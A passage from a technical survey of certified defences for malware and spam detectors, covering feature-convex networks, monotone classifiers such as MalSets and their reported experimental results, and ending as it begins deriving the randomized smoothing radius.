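The $\ell_1$ certificate is the loosest. On the tangent, the smallest attack lowers the second feature by 3, which reduces the score by 2 points per unit. In the real function, that feature stops affecting the score once it reaches zero, after 2 units, and the attacker must then lower the first feature, which reduces the score by only 1 point per unit. The $\ell_\infty$ certificate is exact because the attack lowers both features together and crosses the boundary just as the second one reaches zero.

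Without a feature map, the benign region is convex, so a builder can recover the radius lost by using the tangent by computing the distance from the point to that region. This is a standard optimization problem with reliable solvers. The tangent gives a smaller radius but needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Which data a convex score can separate

A harmful set $X_1$ and a benign set $X_2$ are convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of $X_2$ and none of $X_1$. For a finite data set, this means that no harmful input is a weighted average of benign ones. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that an input-convex ReLU network can fit any such data set perfectly, even without a feature map.

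Convex separability depends on the order of the two sets. Harmful inputs with benign ones on both sides are not convexly separable, but they become so if the labels are swapped. Security data may well resemble the first case. Legitimate software includes games, drivers and word processors, while one family of malware can form a tight cluster. The average of a game's features and a driver's might be close to that cluster.

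However, the problem is less severe than intuition from one or two dimensions suggests. For each cat picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, Pfrommer and colleagues used an optimizer to look for the closest mixture of all 5,000 dog pictures, and then did the reverse. Every attempt left an $\ell_1$ error of at least 52, so the training pictures are convexly separable in both directions, and an input-convex network with 100 per cent training accuracy must exist.

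They also prove a result about random data. Draw $M$ harmful and $N$ benign points with $d$ features each, all independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1. The probability that they are convexly separable is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^d,$$

and it is 1 once $d \ge M + N$. The fraction is the chance that, in one given feature, every harmful point lies below every benign point, in which case that feature alone separates them. With two points of each kind the fraction is $1/6$, so three features give a probability of at least 42 per cent and four or more give certainty.

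This theorem doesn't explain the result for cats and dogs. The 10,000 pictures have only 3,072 features each, so the guarantee of certainty doesn't apply. The fraction for 5,000 points of each kind is about $10^{-3008}$, which makes the lower bound practically zero. Even when the guarantee does apply, it means little, because with at least as many features as points, a hyperplane can separate random points under any labelling, including a meaningless one.

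A detector can also separate the training data and still fail on new inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that no CIFAR-10 test picture is a weighted average of training pictures. If a detector's benign region contained only weighted averages of the training dog pictures, it would therefore classify all the training pictures correctly but raise an alarm on every new dog picture.

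### What these networks learn in practice

Pfrommer and colleagues trained an input-convex network to distinguish cats from dogs without the feature map or data augmentation. With cats as the sensitive class, its training accuracy was 73.4 per cent. Its test accuracy was 57.3 per cent at the threshold where both classes had equal accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With dogs as the sensitive class, the figures were 77.2 and 63.9 per cent. Pfrommer and colleagues posed reaching 100 per cent training accuracy as an open problem, and Anderson still listed it as open in 2024.

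In a comparison that used the usual image variations, removing the feature map lowered clean accuracy for both choices of sensitive class but generally increased the certified radii, since the map's Lipschitz constant no longer divided them. Without the map, clean accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with dogs as the sensitive class than with cats, whereas with the map it was about equal.

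Part of the gap between theory and practice arises because non-negative weights are hard to train. Networks normally start from random weights that average zero, so positive and negative contributions cancel, which can't happen when all the weights are non-negative. If each of 200 units outputs 0.5 on average and the average weight is 0.01, every unit in the next layer receives an extra input of $200 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 1$. The outputs drift from layer to layer, and the units within a layer become increasingly alike. Pfrommer and colleagues started their fully connected layers from weights between 0 and 0.003, a rule of thumb that they hoped someone would replace with a principled method.

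*Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Hoedt and Klambauer, 2023) introduced such a method later that year. It starts with negative biases that cancel the drift, and draws the weights from a skewed distribution that holds the correlation between units at one half. For a layer with 200 inputs, the formulas give an average weight of about 0.009 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, with half of the weights below roughly 0.001, so a few strong connections account for most of each unit's input. Networks initialised this way learned faster and generalised better than convex networks with the older initialisation, and they matched an ordinary non-convex network without needing any passthrough connections.

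Evidence that convex networks generalise better than ordinary ones is mixed. Earlier work found that they do, and Pfrommer and colleagues repeat that they tend not to overfit, but Hoedt and Klambauer did not see this benefit. The cats-and-dogs result doesn't support it either, since accuracy fell by 16 points between training and test, although part of that drop may come from balancing the two classes.

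Even with good starting weights, training can get stuck. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (Siahkoohi, 2026) describes how this happens under the two usual ways of keeping weights non-negative. One resets negative weights to zero after each training step, and random variation between batches keeps returning weights to zero. The other trains an unrestricted number $u$ and uses $\log(1 + e^u)$ as the weight. When $u$ drops below about $-3$, less than a twentieth of the training signal reaches it, so the weight barely changes.

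Siahkoohi adds to $u$ the output of a small auxiliary network that takes the current batch as input, to keep weights from getting stuck. After training, the result is an input-convex network of the usual size. On an image reconstruction task, this method reached the same quality about three times faster than the $\log(1 + e^u)$ method. With Hoedt and Klambauer's initialisation, the $\log(1 + e^u)$ method did not train at all on this task. When few weights were stuck, the methods performed equally well.

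The radius theorem holds for any convex score, so the design of the network can improve too. Liu and colleagues add squared terms and distances to the ReLU layers so that the network can represent more convex functions. For example, it can represent $x^2 - 1$ exactly, while ReLUs can only approximate it with straight pieces. They use these networks for optimization, so how much the additions would help a detector is an open question.

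### The 2023 experiments

Pfrommer and colleagues tested feature-convex classifiers on four tasks: handwritten 3s against 8s (MNIST), shirts against T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST), cats against dogs, and malware stored as images (Malimg). The digits and the malware needed no feature map and only a small network, with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. During training, the researchers penalised steep gradients, because the gradient is in the denominator of the radius. This enlarged the radii but reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

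They compared the results with four kinds of certificate:

- Randomized smoothing with Gaussian, Laplacian or uniform noise.
- "Splitting" noise, a variant of smoothing that gives certain rather than highly probable guarantees for $\ell_1$ changes.
- $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool that had won the 2021 and 2022 competitions for neural network verification.
- Two architectures with built-in Lipschitz limits, one for $\ell_2$ changes (Cayley layers) and one for $\ell_\infty$ changes ($\ell_\infty$-distance nets).

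For $\ell_1$ changes, the feature-convex radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks, and about a hundred times those of the smoothing methods on the malware images. For $\ell_2$ changes, they were usually slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, they were comparable to those of smoothing and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. The $\ell_\infty$-distance nets did far better on the digits and the clothes but failed on cats and dogs, where their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

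The dual norm explains why the $\ell_1$ radius is so large. Suppose a malware image has a score of 0.01 that depends equally on all 262,144 bytes, with each entry of the gradient equal to $1/262{,}144$. The $\ell_1$ radius is the score divided by the largest entry, or $0.01 \times 262{,}144 \approx 2{,}621$, which is enough to cover arbitrary changes to 1 per cent of the bytes. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is the score divided by the sum of the entries, which is 1, so it is only 0.01 and lets each byte move by two or three steps out of 255. A large $\ell_1$ radius can therefore be due mostly to the size of the input.

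The method's clearest advantage is speed. These are the average times in seconds to certify one input:

| Method | Digits | Malware | Clothes | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN (one radius) | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
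| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| $\ell_\infty$-distance net | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

Certifying a malware file with the feature-convex network took 0.003 seconds, nearly 40,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing, which took about 112 seconds. The comparison favored smoothing, because Pfrommer and colleagues classified only 10,000 noisy copies of each input and extrapolated the radius that 100,000 would give. The Cayley layers were the only faster method, and they were faster only on the digits.

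The comparison was less favourable to $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on networks with one hidden layer of 200 units and stopped each attempt after 30 seconds. They trained these networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, even for the $\ell_1$ comparison. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN was still the only method whose $\ell_1$ radii rivalled those of the feature-convex networks, and it might have beaten them with a stronger set-up.

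All of these competing methods are several years old. Lipschitz architectures in particular have advanced since then, as *LipNeXt* shows, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best methods of 2026. Newer methods don't affect the feature-convex certificate's theorem or run time.

### A malware test without benign files

The malware experiment used Malimg, a 2011 collection of 25 malware families that contains no benign files. Pfrommer and colleagues used the largest family, Allaple.A, with 2,949 files, as the "benign" class, and an equally large random selection from the other 24 families as the sensitive class. The certificates therefore prove that a small enough change to a file from one of those 24 families can't make the classifier label it Allaple.A.

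They left out clean programs because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing them, and they wanted others to be able to reproduce the work. That is reasonable for a paper about a general method, but it means the results don't include the rate of false alarms on legitimate software, which is the number a malware scanner's builder needs most. The clean accuracy for class 2 only measures how well the model recognises one family of malware.

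The substitution probably also made the task easier. A single family is likely to be much more uniform than the software on an ordinary computer, and a convex region can enclose a compact cluster with a wide margin. Pfrommer and colleagues interpret families with large radii as lying further from the stand-in benign class. With real benign files, the benign region would have to cover software as different as games and drivers. It might then come much closer to the malware, which would shrink the radii, or include some malware, which would cause misses.

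The data has other weaknesses. One family, Yuner.A, contained duplicate images, and Pfrommer and colleagues left it out of their plots of each family's radii. They also chose the test files at random from the whole collection, so copies of the same file could be in both the training and test data. They describe the task as relatively simple, with near-perfect accuracy achievable.

They extended the experiment with the two-stage design, in which a second network names the family of each flagged file. The combined system was right 96.5 per cent of the time, again with one malware family used in place of clean software.

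They also say an immediate practical impact is unlikely because of the problem with norm balls described in the previous section. That objection would apply even if the test had included benign files.

The EMBER2024 collection now makes a more informative test possible because it covers benign as well as malicious files. It also supplies the features that a scanner would read, so researchers don't have to share the programs themselves. They could measure the false-alarm rate of a feature-convex detector trained on it, and the detector's certificates would cover changes to those features instead of raw bytes. No independent replication of the malware experiment seems to have appeared, with or without benign files.

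### More than one benign region

Three of the same researchers soon published a way to avoid the limit to a single convex benign region. Anderson and colleagues use scores of the form

$$g(x) = \min_{i} \max_{j} \left(a_{ij}^\top x + b_{ij}\right).$$

Each inner maximum is a convex function made of flat pieces, and the score is the lowest of these functions' values. An input is benign if any one of the convex functions classifies it as benign, so the benign region can be a collection of separate convex regions, such as one for games and another for drivers. In the earlier example, where harmful inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, $\min\{1 - x, 1 + x\}$ works without a feature map. Anderson and colleagues prove that every ReLU network equals some function of this form, but finding an efficient version for a given network remains an open problem.

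The lowest score inside a ball is the smallest of the convex functions' minimums over that ball, and convex optimization can find these exactly. The certificate therefore has none of the slack that the tangent left in the worked examples. The same calculation finds the worst attack, so a failed certificate always comes with an actual evasion inside the ball, which loose bound propagation does not guarantee.

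When distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, a model with 15 convex functions of 15 pieces each had larger certified $\ell_\infty$ radii than an ordinary network certified by $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. Checking one image at one radius took 0.48 seconds for the first model and 3.67 seconds for the ordinary network. The ordinary network was again small, with 100 hidden units, the fewest that gave comparable clean accuracy.

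The exact method is about 300 times slower than the tangent method, which took 0.0016 seconds on the same digits, and it has to repeat its check at several radii to find the largest one it can certify. That is practical for evaluating a test set, but less so for a filter that has to certify every message as it arrives. Neither method has been shown to work on real spam or on malware mixed with legitimate software. Anderson and colleagues tested the exact method only on digits and on a simulated car that had to brake at a crossing.

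## Certifying against any amount of added content with monotone detectors

A feature-convex certificate covers changes up to some radius, and an attacker who pads malware with harmless code can keep adding until the change exceeds that radius. With a monotone detector, any flagged file stays flagged after any number of additions, as long as the attacker can only raise feature values. The drawback is lower accuracy, because the detector can't treat anything an attacker could add as a sign that a file is harmless.

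### The basic result

Let $E$ be the feature extractor and $g$ the score. The result needs two conditions:

- No permitted change lowers any feature, so $E(z) \le E(T(z))$, entry by entry, for every file $z$ and every permitted change $T$.
- The score never falls when features rise, so $g(x) \le g(x')$ whenever $x \le x'$.

If the detector flags $z$, then

$$g(E(T(z))) + \tau \;\ge\; g(E(z)) + \tau \;>\; 0,$$

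so it also flags $T(z)$. The same argument applies to the next change and the one after that, so no sequence of permitted changes causes a miss. Gimenez and colleagues prove the result in this general form, for whatever set of changes the attacker has available.

The proof holds for additions of any size and for any alarm threshold $\tau$, so a builder can change the threshold later without a new proof. Every flagged input is automatically certified, so certified accuracy against additions equals the share of unaltered malware that the detector catches.

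The second condition is easy to enforce. A linear model needs non-negative weights, and a neural network can use non-negative weights in every layer with non-decreasing activations such as ReLU. Some decision-tree software has a setting that prevents the score from falling when a feature value rises. The first condition depends on the extractor and on what attackers can do, so training the scoring function can't enforce it.

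### The padded spam message again

The toy spam filter flagged messages scoring above 2. It gave "pills" a weight of 3, "discount" 2, "meeting" $-2$ and "regards" $-1.5$, and a spammer got past it by adding the last two words, a good-word attack. Setting the negative weights to zero makes the filter monotone. The padded message now scores

$$3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5,$$

the same as before the padding, and the filter blocks it.

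Now suppose a pharmacist writes to a colleague about a meeting on pills. The old filter scored this message $3 - 2 = 1$ and passed it, but the monotone filter scores it 3 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 3 would let the pharmacist's message through and still stop the padded spam, but the filter would then miss any spam whose only suspicious word is "pills".

False alarms are also harder for honest senders to avoid. An employee who forwards the spam to the IT department can't get it delivered by adding an explanation, because no added text lowers the score. For the same reason, anyone who can insert suspicious words into somebody else's message can get it blocked, which matters when a rival profits from false alarms.

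The guarantee doesn't cover removals. If the spammer misspells "pills" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score drops from 5 to 2 and the message passes. Misspelling a word is much easier than removing a function from a working program, so monotonicity alone protects spam filters less than malware scanners. But in the PDF tests by Chen and colleagues, deletions within one branch could still get most malicious files past a monotone model.

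### Choosing features that attackers can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined which features of an existing malware detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. All the features were either yes-or-no features or counts that they converted to yes-or-no features.

Imported functions could be used as features unchanged, because anyone can import a function and never use it, but removing one that the malware needs takes work. Digital signatures are easy to strip and hard to obtain, so the researchers reversed that feature, recording 1 when a trusted signature is missing. A monotone detector can therefore use a sign that a file is harmless, provided that attackers can't forge it.

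The researchers also had to merge some features because attackers can swap one for another. An attacker can easily switch packers, which are tools that compress or disguise a program, and this turns one feature off and another on. A single feature for "uses any packer" avoids this. The researchers also merged functions that a program imports at the start with functions that it loads while running.

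They dropped features that attackers can change freely in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They also dropped short sequences of system calls, because inserting an extra call breaks up a sequence and so removes a feature. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9 per cent of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0 per cent. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent. Incer and colleagues call the gap of about 13 points the cost of security. The two detectors differ in their features as well as in the monotone constraint,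 so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Both detectors got worse over time. The monotone one trained in March 2013 caught 57 per cent of malware at first but only 44 per cent in June 2014, while its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent. The ordinary detector's catch rate fell from 68 to 47 per cent. The certificate doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover new malware that the detector never flags.

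Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and raising an alarm if either did. In one test, the monotone detector caught 56 per cent, the ordinary one caught 69 per cent, and together they caught 73 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. The combination keeps the monotone detector's one-sided guarantee because the ordinary detector can add alarms but can't cancel them. Added content therefore can't hide the 56 per cent that the monotone detector catches, though it may hide the other 17.

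### Non-negative neural networks

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks and linear models in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. After each training step, they reset any negative weight to zero. Harmless features still influence training because they help set the threshold, but they can't lower a file's score afterwards.

They tested two malware detectors and two spam filters against an attacker who knew the model completely and could only add content. One malware detector was MalConv, a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input, and the other was a linear model based on particular six-byte sequences. The spam filters were linear models based on the 10,000 most common words in two public collections of email. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary model, then for the non-negative one.

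| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Harmful inputs caught | Evaded by additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1%, 89.4% | 97.2%, 88.8% | 95.4%, 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5%, 91.1% | 98.7%, 88.5% | 100%, 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5%, 82.6% | 99.3%, 82.0% | 100%, 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7%, 93.6% | 99.9%, 94.0% | 100%, 0% |

Evading the ordinary models took little added content. Adding seven words was enough for every message in the 2006 collection to evade them, and four words were enough for every message in the 2007 collection. For malicious files, 41 added byte sequences were enough for every file.

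The 0.6 per cent for MalConv is consistent with the theorem, because the network relied on a feature that additions could lower. MalConv reads a fixed length of about 2.1 million bytes and fills the rest of a shorter file with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than benign ones, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Adding content to a file, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding symbol to carry no information, which would remove the effect.

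A network isn't protected just because its last layer has non-negative weights and receives non-negative inputs, since added content can still lower those inputs through negative weights in earlier layers. Fleshman and colleagues write that this condition is enough, although they constrained every layer in their own experiments. Herzog and colleagues later constrained only the last layer, and an attacker with full knowledge evaded the network every time.

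For malware, most of the lost accuracy came from misses, which they regard as acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs. The spam results are harder to defend because, if the test mail had the same mix as the full collections, the non-negative filters flagged about 15 per cent of legitimate messages from 2006 and 7 per cent from 2007. Those rates are too high for a mail provider to use such a filter alone.

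Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, also started with strictly non-negative weights, then tried relaxing the constraint to regain accuracy. The simple proof no longer applies once a network can have negative weights.

### Watching a program while it runs

A static scanner can examine little of a packed program, so Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to detectors that run the program and monitor its behaviour. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a monotone detector of this kind, built by researchers mostly at Kaspersky Lab. The detector reads a log of a program's actions, such as opening files and starting other programs.

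A log only grows while the program runs, so a monotone detector's score can never fall. Without monotonicity, the verdict can switch back and forth, which is a problem for a detector on a user's computer because it has to stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

To make the network monotone, Chistyakov and colleagues replaced its weights with their absolute values. The original model combined information from different parts of the log by taking minimums, maximums and averages, but they kept only the maximums because new log lines can lower a minimum or an average.

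They trained the models on 2.9 million logs and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious log scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Complete logs | Live detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Three monotone versions | 0.987 to 0.994 | 0.987 to 0.994 |

On complete logs, the monotone versions ranked thousands of times as many pairs wrongly as the ordinary network did. In live detection, a single false alarm can stop a harmless program at any moment, so what matters is the highest score a log ever reaches. By that measure, the ordinary network was almost useless on a sample of 1,000 logs. The monotone versions did equally well by both measures, because their highest score is always the one for the complete log.

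Here monotonicity improved detection even without an attacker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary network, though, which was trained only on complete logs. Chistyakov and colleagues explain that partial logs are hard to label because malware may run for a long time before it does anything harmful.

In one example, after about 350 events, the monotone network flagged a program that was encrypting a user's files, early enough to save the remaining files. The drawback is that a harmless program can never lower its score, so one that runs for weeks and does something slightly suspicious now and then may eventually cross the threshold.

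### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

In *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad* (2019), Microsoft reported that in late 2018 it had added monotone models, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, to its Defender antivirus product. The first were linear. By July 2019, three monotone classifiers were running alongside the ordinary ones.

The monotone models caught less malware overall, but they caught some that the others missed. According to Microsoft, one of them blocked malware that no other model blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the best evidence that monotone models are useful outside the laboratory, although the company published no false-alarm rate.

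Microsoft's main example is malware with a valid digital signature. Some criminals obtain signing certificates by impersonating registered businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga carried such a signature. Microsoft's monotone models do not use signatures, whereas Incer and colleagues treated the lack of a signature from a short list of trusted signers as evidence that a file was malicious. Their approach is safe only as long as no attacker obtains a signature from one of those signers.

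Defender combines all its classifiers in another model that makes the decision. This model may not preserve the guarantee, because if added content lowers the ordinary classifiers' scores, the combined score may fall even though the monotone score doesn't. The whole product would have the certificate only if an alarm from a monotone classifier were enough to block a file.

### Every robust detector is monotone on some features

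Gimenez and colleagues prove a converse to the basic result. Any detector that is robust to a set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on transformed features that those changes never lower. This suggests that the accuracy losses so far come from the choice of features rather than from monotonicity being too strict a requirement.

A simple version of the proof uses the robust detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can lower this feature from 1 to 0. We can then define a new detector that raises an alarm when the feature is 1. This detector is monotone and gives the same verdict as the original on every file. Gimenez and colleagues build their features from the detector's score instead, but the verdict is safer because a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold.

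The proof shows that requiring a detector to be monotone doesn't exclude any robust detector. If a monotone detector performs poorly, then either better features exist or no robust detector would do well. The proof doesn't help anyone find good features, because computing them requires the robust detector that the builder is looking for.

### Hand-picked features against standard ones

Gimenez and colleagues compared two feature sets for Windows programs. For the first, they hand-picked 40 features that are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of sections in the file. The second was EMBER, with several thousand features. They trained each model on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, then ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected. A file counts as surviving if none of the attacks got it past the model.

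| Model | Hand-picked: AUC | Hand-picked: survived | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

No attack evaded the monotone trees on the hand-picked features, as the theorem predicts, but the monotone constraint lowered their AUC by 16 points. Attacks evaded the ordinary trees on only 2 of the 200 files, so almost all of the protection in this test came from the features. The constraint does give the builder a proof that also covers untried attacks, as long as those attacks can't lower the features. Gimenez and colleagues prefer an ordinary model on these features, a random forest with an AUC of 94.6 per cent that withstood the attacks on 98.5 per cent of files.

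On the EMBER features, monotonicity reduced accuracy without making the models harder to evade. Many of these features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content. The constraint can then help the attacker, because lowering a feature can never raise a monotone score.

The researchers dropped the fragile features by keeping only the EMBER features whose values never fell in any of 1,033 examples of altered files. With these features, every attack on the monotone trees failed, and their AUC was 86.7 per cent, about 10 points higher than with the hand-picked features. Every attack on the ordinary trees also failed, and their AUC was 93.8 per cent.

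### ERDALT and learned features

Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn suitable features from examples of attacks, with a design called ERDALT. A first layer $L$ computes new features as weighted sums of the original features $x$, and a monotone network turns the new features into a score. Each known attack changes the original features by some vector $\delta$. Training penalises any negative entry in $L\delta$, to keep the known attacks from lowering the new features.

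For example, when an attacker swaps one Windows function for an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so $\delta = (-1, 1)$. Training penalises a new feature that copies the first count but allows one that adds the two counts, because the swap doesn't change the sum.

If the attacker makes $n$ changes in a row, then

$$L(x + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n) = Lx + L\delta_1 + \dots + L\delta_n \;\ge\; Lx,$$

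provided that no $L\delta_i$ has a negative entry. The new features never fall, and neither does the score. This is a real certificate if the builder knows every $\delta$ that an attacker can produce and there are finitely many of them.

In practice, the builder has only a sample of attacks, so a new kind of attack may lower the new features. The same edit can also produce a different $\delta$ in each file. Added text that lowers a letter's share from 0.20 to 0.10 in one file can lower it from 0.40 to 0.20 in another. Even for known attacks, the penalty only discourages negative entries in $L\delta$, so the builder would have to check afterwards that none remain. For these reasons, Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only empirically robust.

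On the EMBER features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0 per cent and withstood the attacks on 96 per cent of files. The latter figure fell to 91 per cent without the monotone constraint and to 71.5 per cent without the first layer. Ordinary boosted trees retrained on the altered files withstood the attacks about as well and had a higher AUC of 97.6 per cent, so ERDALT, which also lacks a proof of robustness, has no clear practical advantage so far.

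### MalSets: keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues found a more successful way to learn features that additions can't lower. Their detector, MalSets, reads the set of text strings extracted from an Android app, such as the names of permissions and system calls. It converts each string separately into 200 numbers, called channels, and pools the results into one list of 200 numbers for the whole app.

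An ordinary neural network in effect pools by adding, because its first layer sums the numbers for the features present. MalSets instead keeps the largest value in each channel.

A toy version with two channels shows the difference. The first channel measures signs of harm, the second measures signs of ordinary software, and the score is the first minus the second. The malware contains one string, with values $(3, 0)$. The attacker adds three harmless strings, each with values $(-1, 2)$.

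| Pooling | Before | After the additions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $(3, 0)$ | $(0, 6)$ | 3 | $-6$ |
| Maximum | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ | 3 | 1 |

Summing the strings' values erases the evidence in the first channel, while taking the maximum preserves it. But an attacker can still lower the score under maximum pooling, because the score subtracts the second channel. If the attacker adds a string with values $(0, 4)$, the pooled values become $(3, 4)$ and the score drops to $-1$.

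MalSets prevents this by giving every channel a non-negative weight in the final score:

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{j} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Here $S$ is the app's set of strings, $\phi_j(s)$ is the value of string $s$ in channel $j$, and $b$ is a constant. Adding strings to $S$ can't lower any of the maximums, so it can't lower the score.

Only the final weights need a constraint. The network that computes $\phi_j$ can be as complicated as the builder likes, because it processes each string separately, so adding strings doesn't change the values of the others. As in the converse, the design puts a monotone detector on top of transformed features, but here the builder can train the features directly.

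MalSets also has no fixed list of features. A general-purpose language model from OpenAI turns each string into numbers, so the detector can use strings that first appeared after training.

### Zero evasions on 224,965 apps

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the 2021 apps and updated it every month with labels for 400 new apps. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

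Five kinds of attacker could add at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The table gives the average share of originally detected malware that each attacker got past the detectors that had no monotone constraint.

| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | no knowledge of the detector | 62.3% |
| Informed random | the detector's features | 82.8% |
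| AdvDroidZero | the features, and a search guided by test queries | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | the features, and the score after each addition | 89.5% |
| White-box | complete knowledge of the detector | 96.4% |

None of them ever evaded MalSets or the other monotone detectors. Herzog and colleagues calculated the effect of each addition from a record of the features it brings in, without building and running the altered apps. That is a limitation for the nonzero success rates in the table, but it matters little for the zeros, which follow from the theorem. The tests mainly confirm that the monotone detectors are implemented correctly.

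The white-box attacker still succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time against a version of MalSets with maximum pooling but no constraint on the final weights. The constraint is therefore essential, but it lowers the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 100.

| Design | F1 without constraint | F1 when monotone | Relative loss |
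|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| Maximum pooling, fixed list of 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 18.4% |
| MalSets (maximum pooling, all strings) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets scored 14.5 points higher than the monotone boosted trees and beat ten of the twelve existing detectors, most of which have no protection against additions. All the scores are low. A detector with an F1 of 38.4 and equal precision and recall would miss more than 60 per cent of the malware, and more than 60 per cent of its alarms would be false. The task is hard because malware is rare in this collection and keeps changing, but a scanner with these results would need other detectors alongside it.

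### Malware that differs only by what is missing

Part of the loss is unavoidable for a given set of features. Suppose a harmless app has every feature of some malicious app plus a few more, such as a help page and a privacy policy. A monotone detector has to give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. The malware differs only in lacking the extra features, and an attacker could add those.

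More detailed features make such cases rarer. By Herzog and colleagues' count, 32 per cent of the malware had this problem when the detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings. The share fell to 14 per cent with a list of 100,000 strings and to 3 per cent with every string. The longer list also raised the F1 score of the monotone boosted trees from 23.9 to 28.2, but it made a linear model worse.

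The pooling method also affects accuracy. A monotone version that sums non-negative channels is just as safe as MalSets, but its F1 score was 36.3 instead of 38.4. When channels are summed, many weak signs of harm can add up in a large harmless app, whereas taking the maximum counts repeated weak signs no more than the strongest one.

### When the constraint is worth its cost

Whether a builder should accept a loss of 10 points of F1 depends on how much malware attackers alter. Herzog and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a white-box attacker alters every malicious app and the altered apps also enter the monthly retraining. MalSets kept its score of 38.4. The version without the constraint fell from 48.1 to 36.7 when the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed, and to 30.3 when the attacker continued until the app looked so harmless that analysts were unlikely to pick it for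 labelling.

Monthly retraining on altered malware therefore gave the unconstrained version much of the protection that the constraint provides. MalSets was clearly ahead only against the attacker who also avoided the analysts. If few attackers pad their malware, the unconstrained version is likely to be better. Running both and flagging any file that either one flags, as Incer and colleagues did, would avoid having to guess how many attackers do so, but it would produce the false alarms of both detectors.

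Retraining also exposes a monotone detector to attackers who tamper with its training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that someone could add harmful features to benign samples, and leave a defence to future work. They also consider it an open problem to remove harmful features from an app without breaking it.

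## Adapting smoothing, voting and cost matrices to one class

Feature-convex and monotone detectors need a special architecture. A builder who wants to keep an ordinary model can instead run it on many altered copies or pieces of each input and count the outputs as votes. Most voting methods were designed to protect every class equally. Lowering the share of votes needed for an alarm increases the certified radius for the harmful class and reduces it for the benign class.

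### Deriving the Gaussian smoothing radius

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed detector from any base detector by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of an input $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base detector flags the noisy input. The smoothed detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is above one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that can be certified from $p(x)$ alone.

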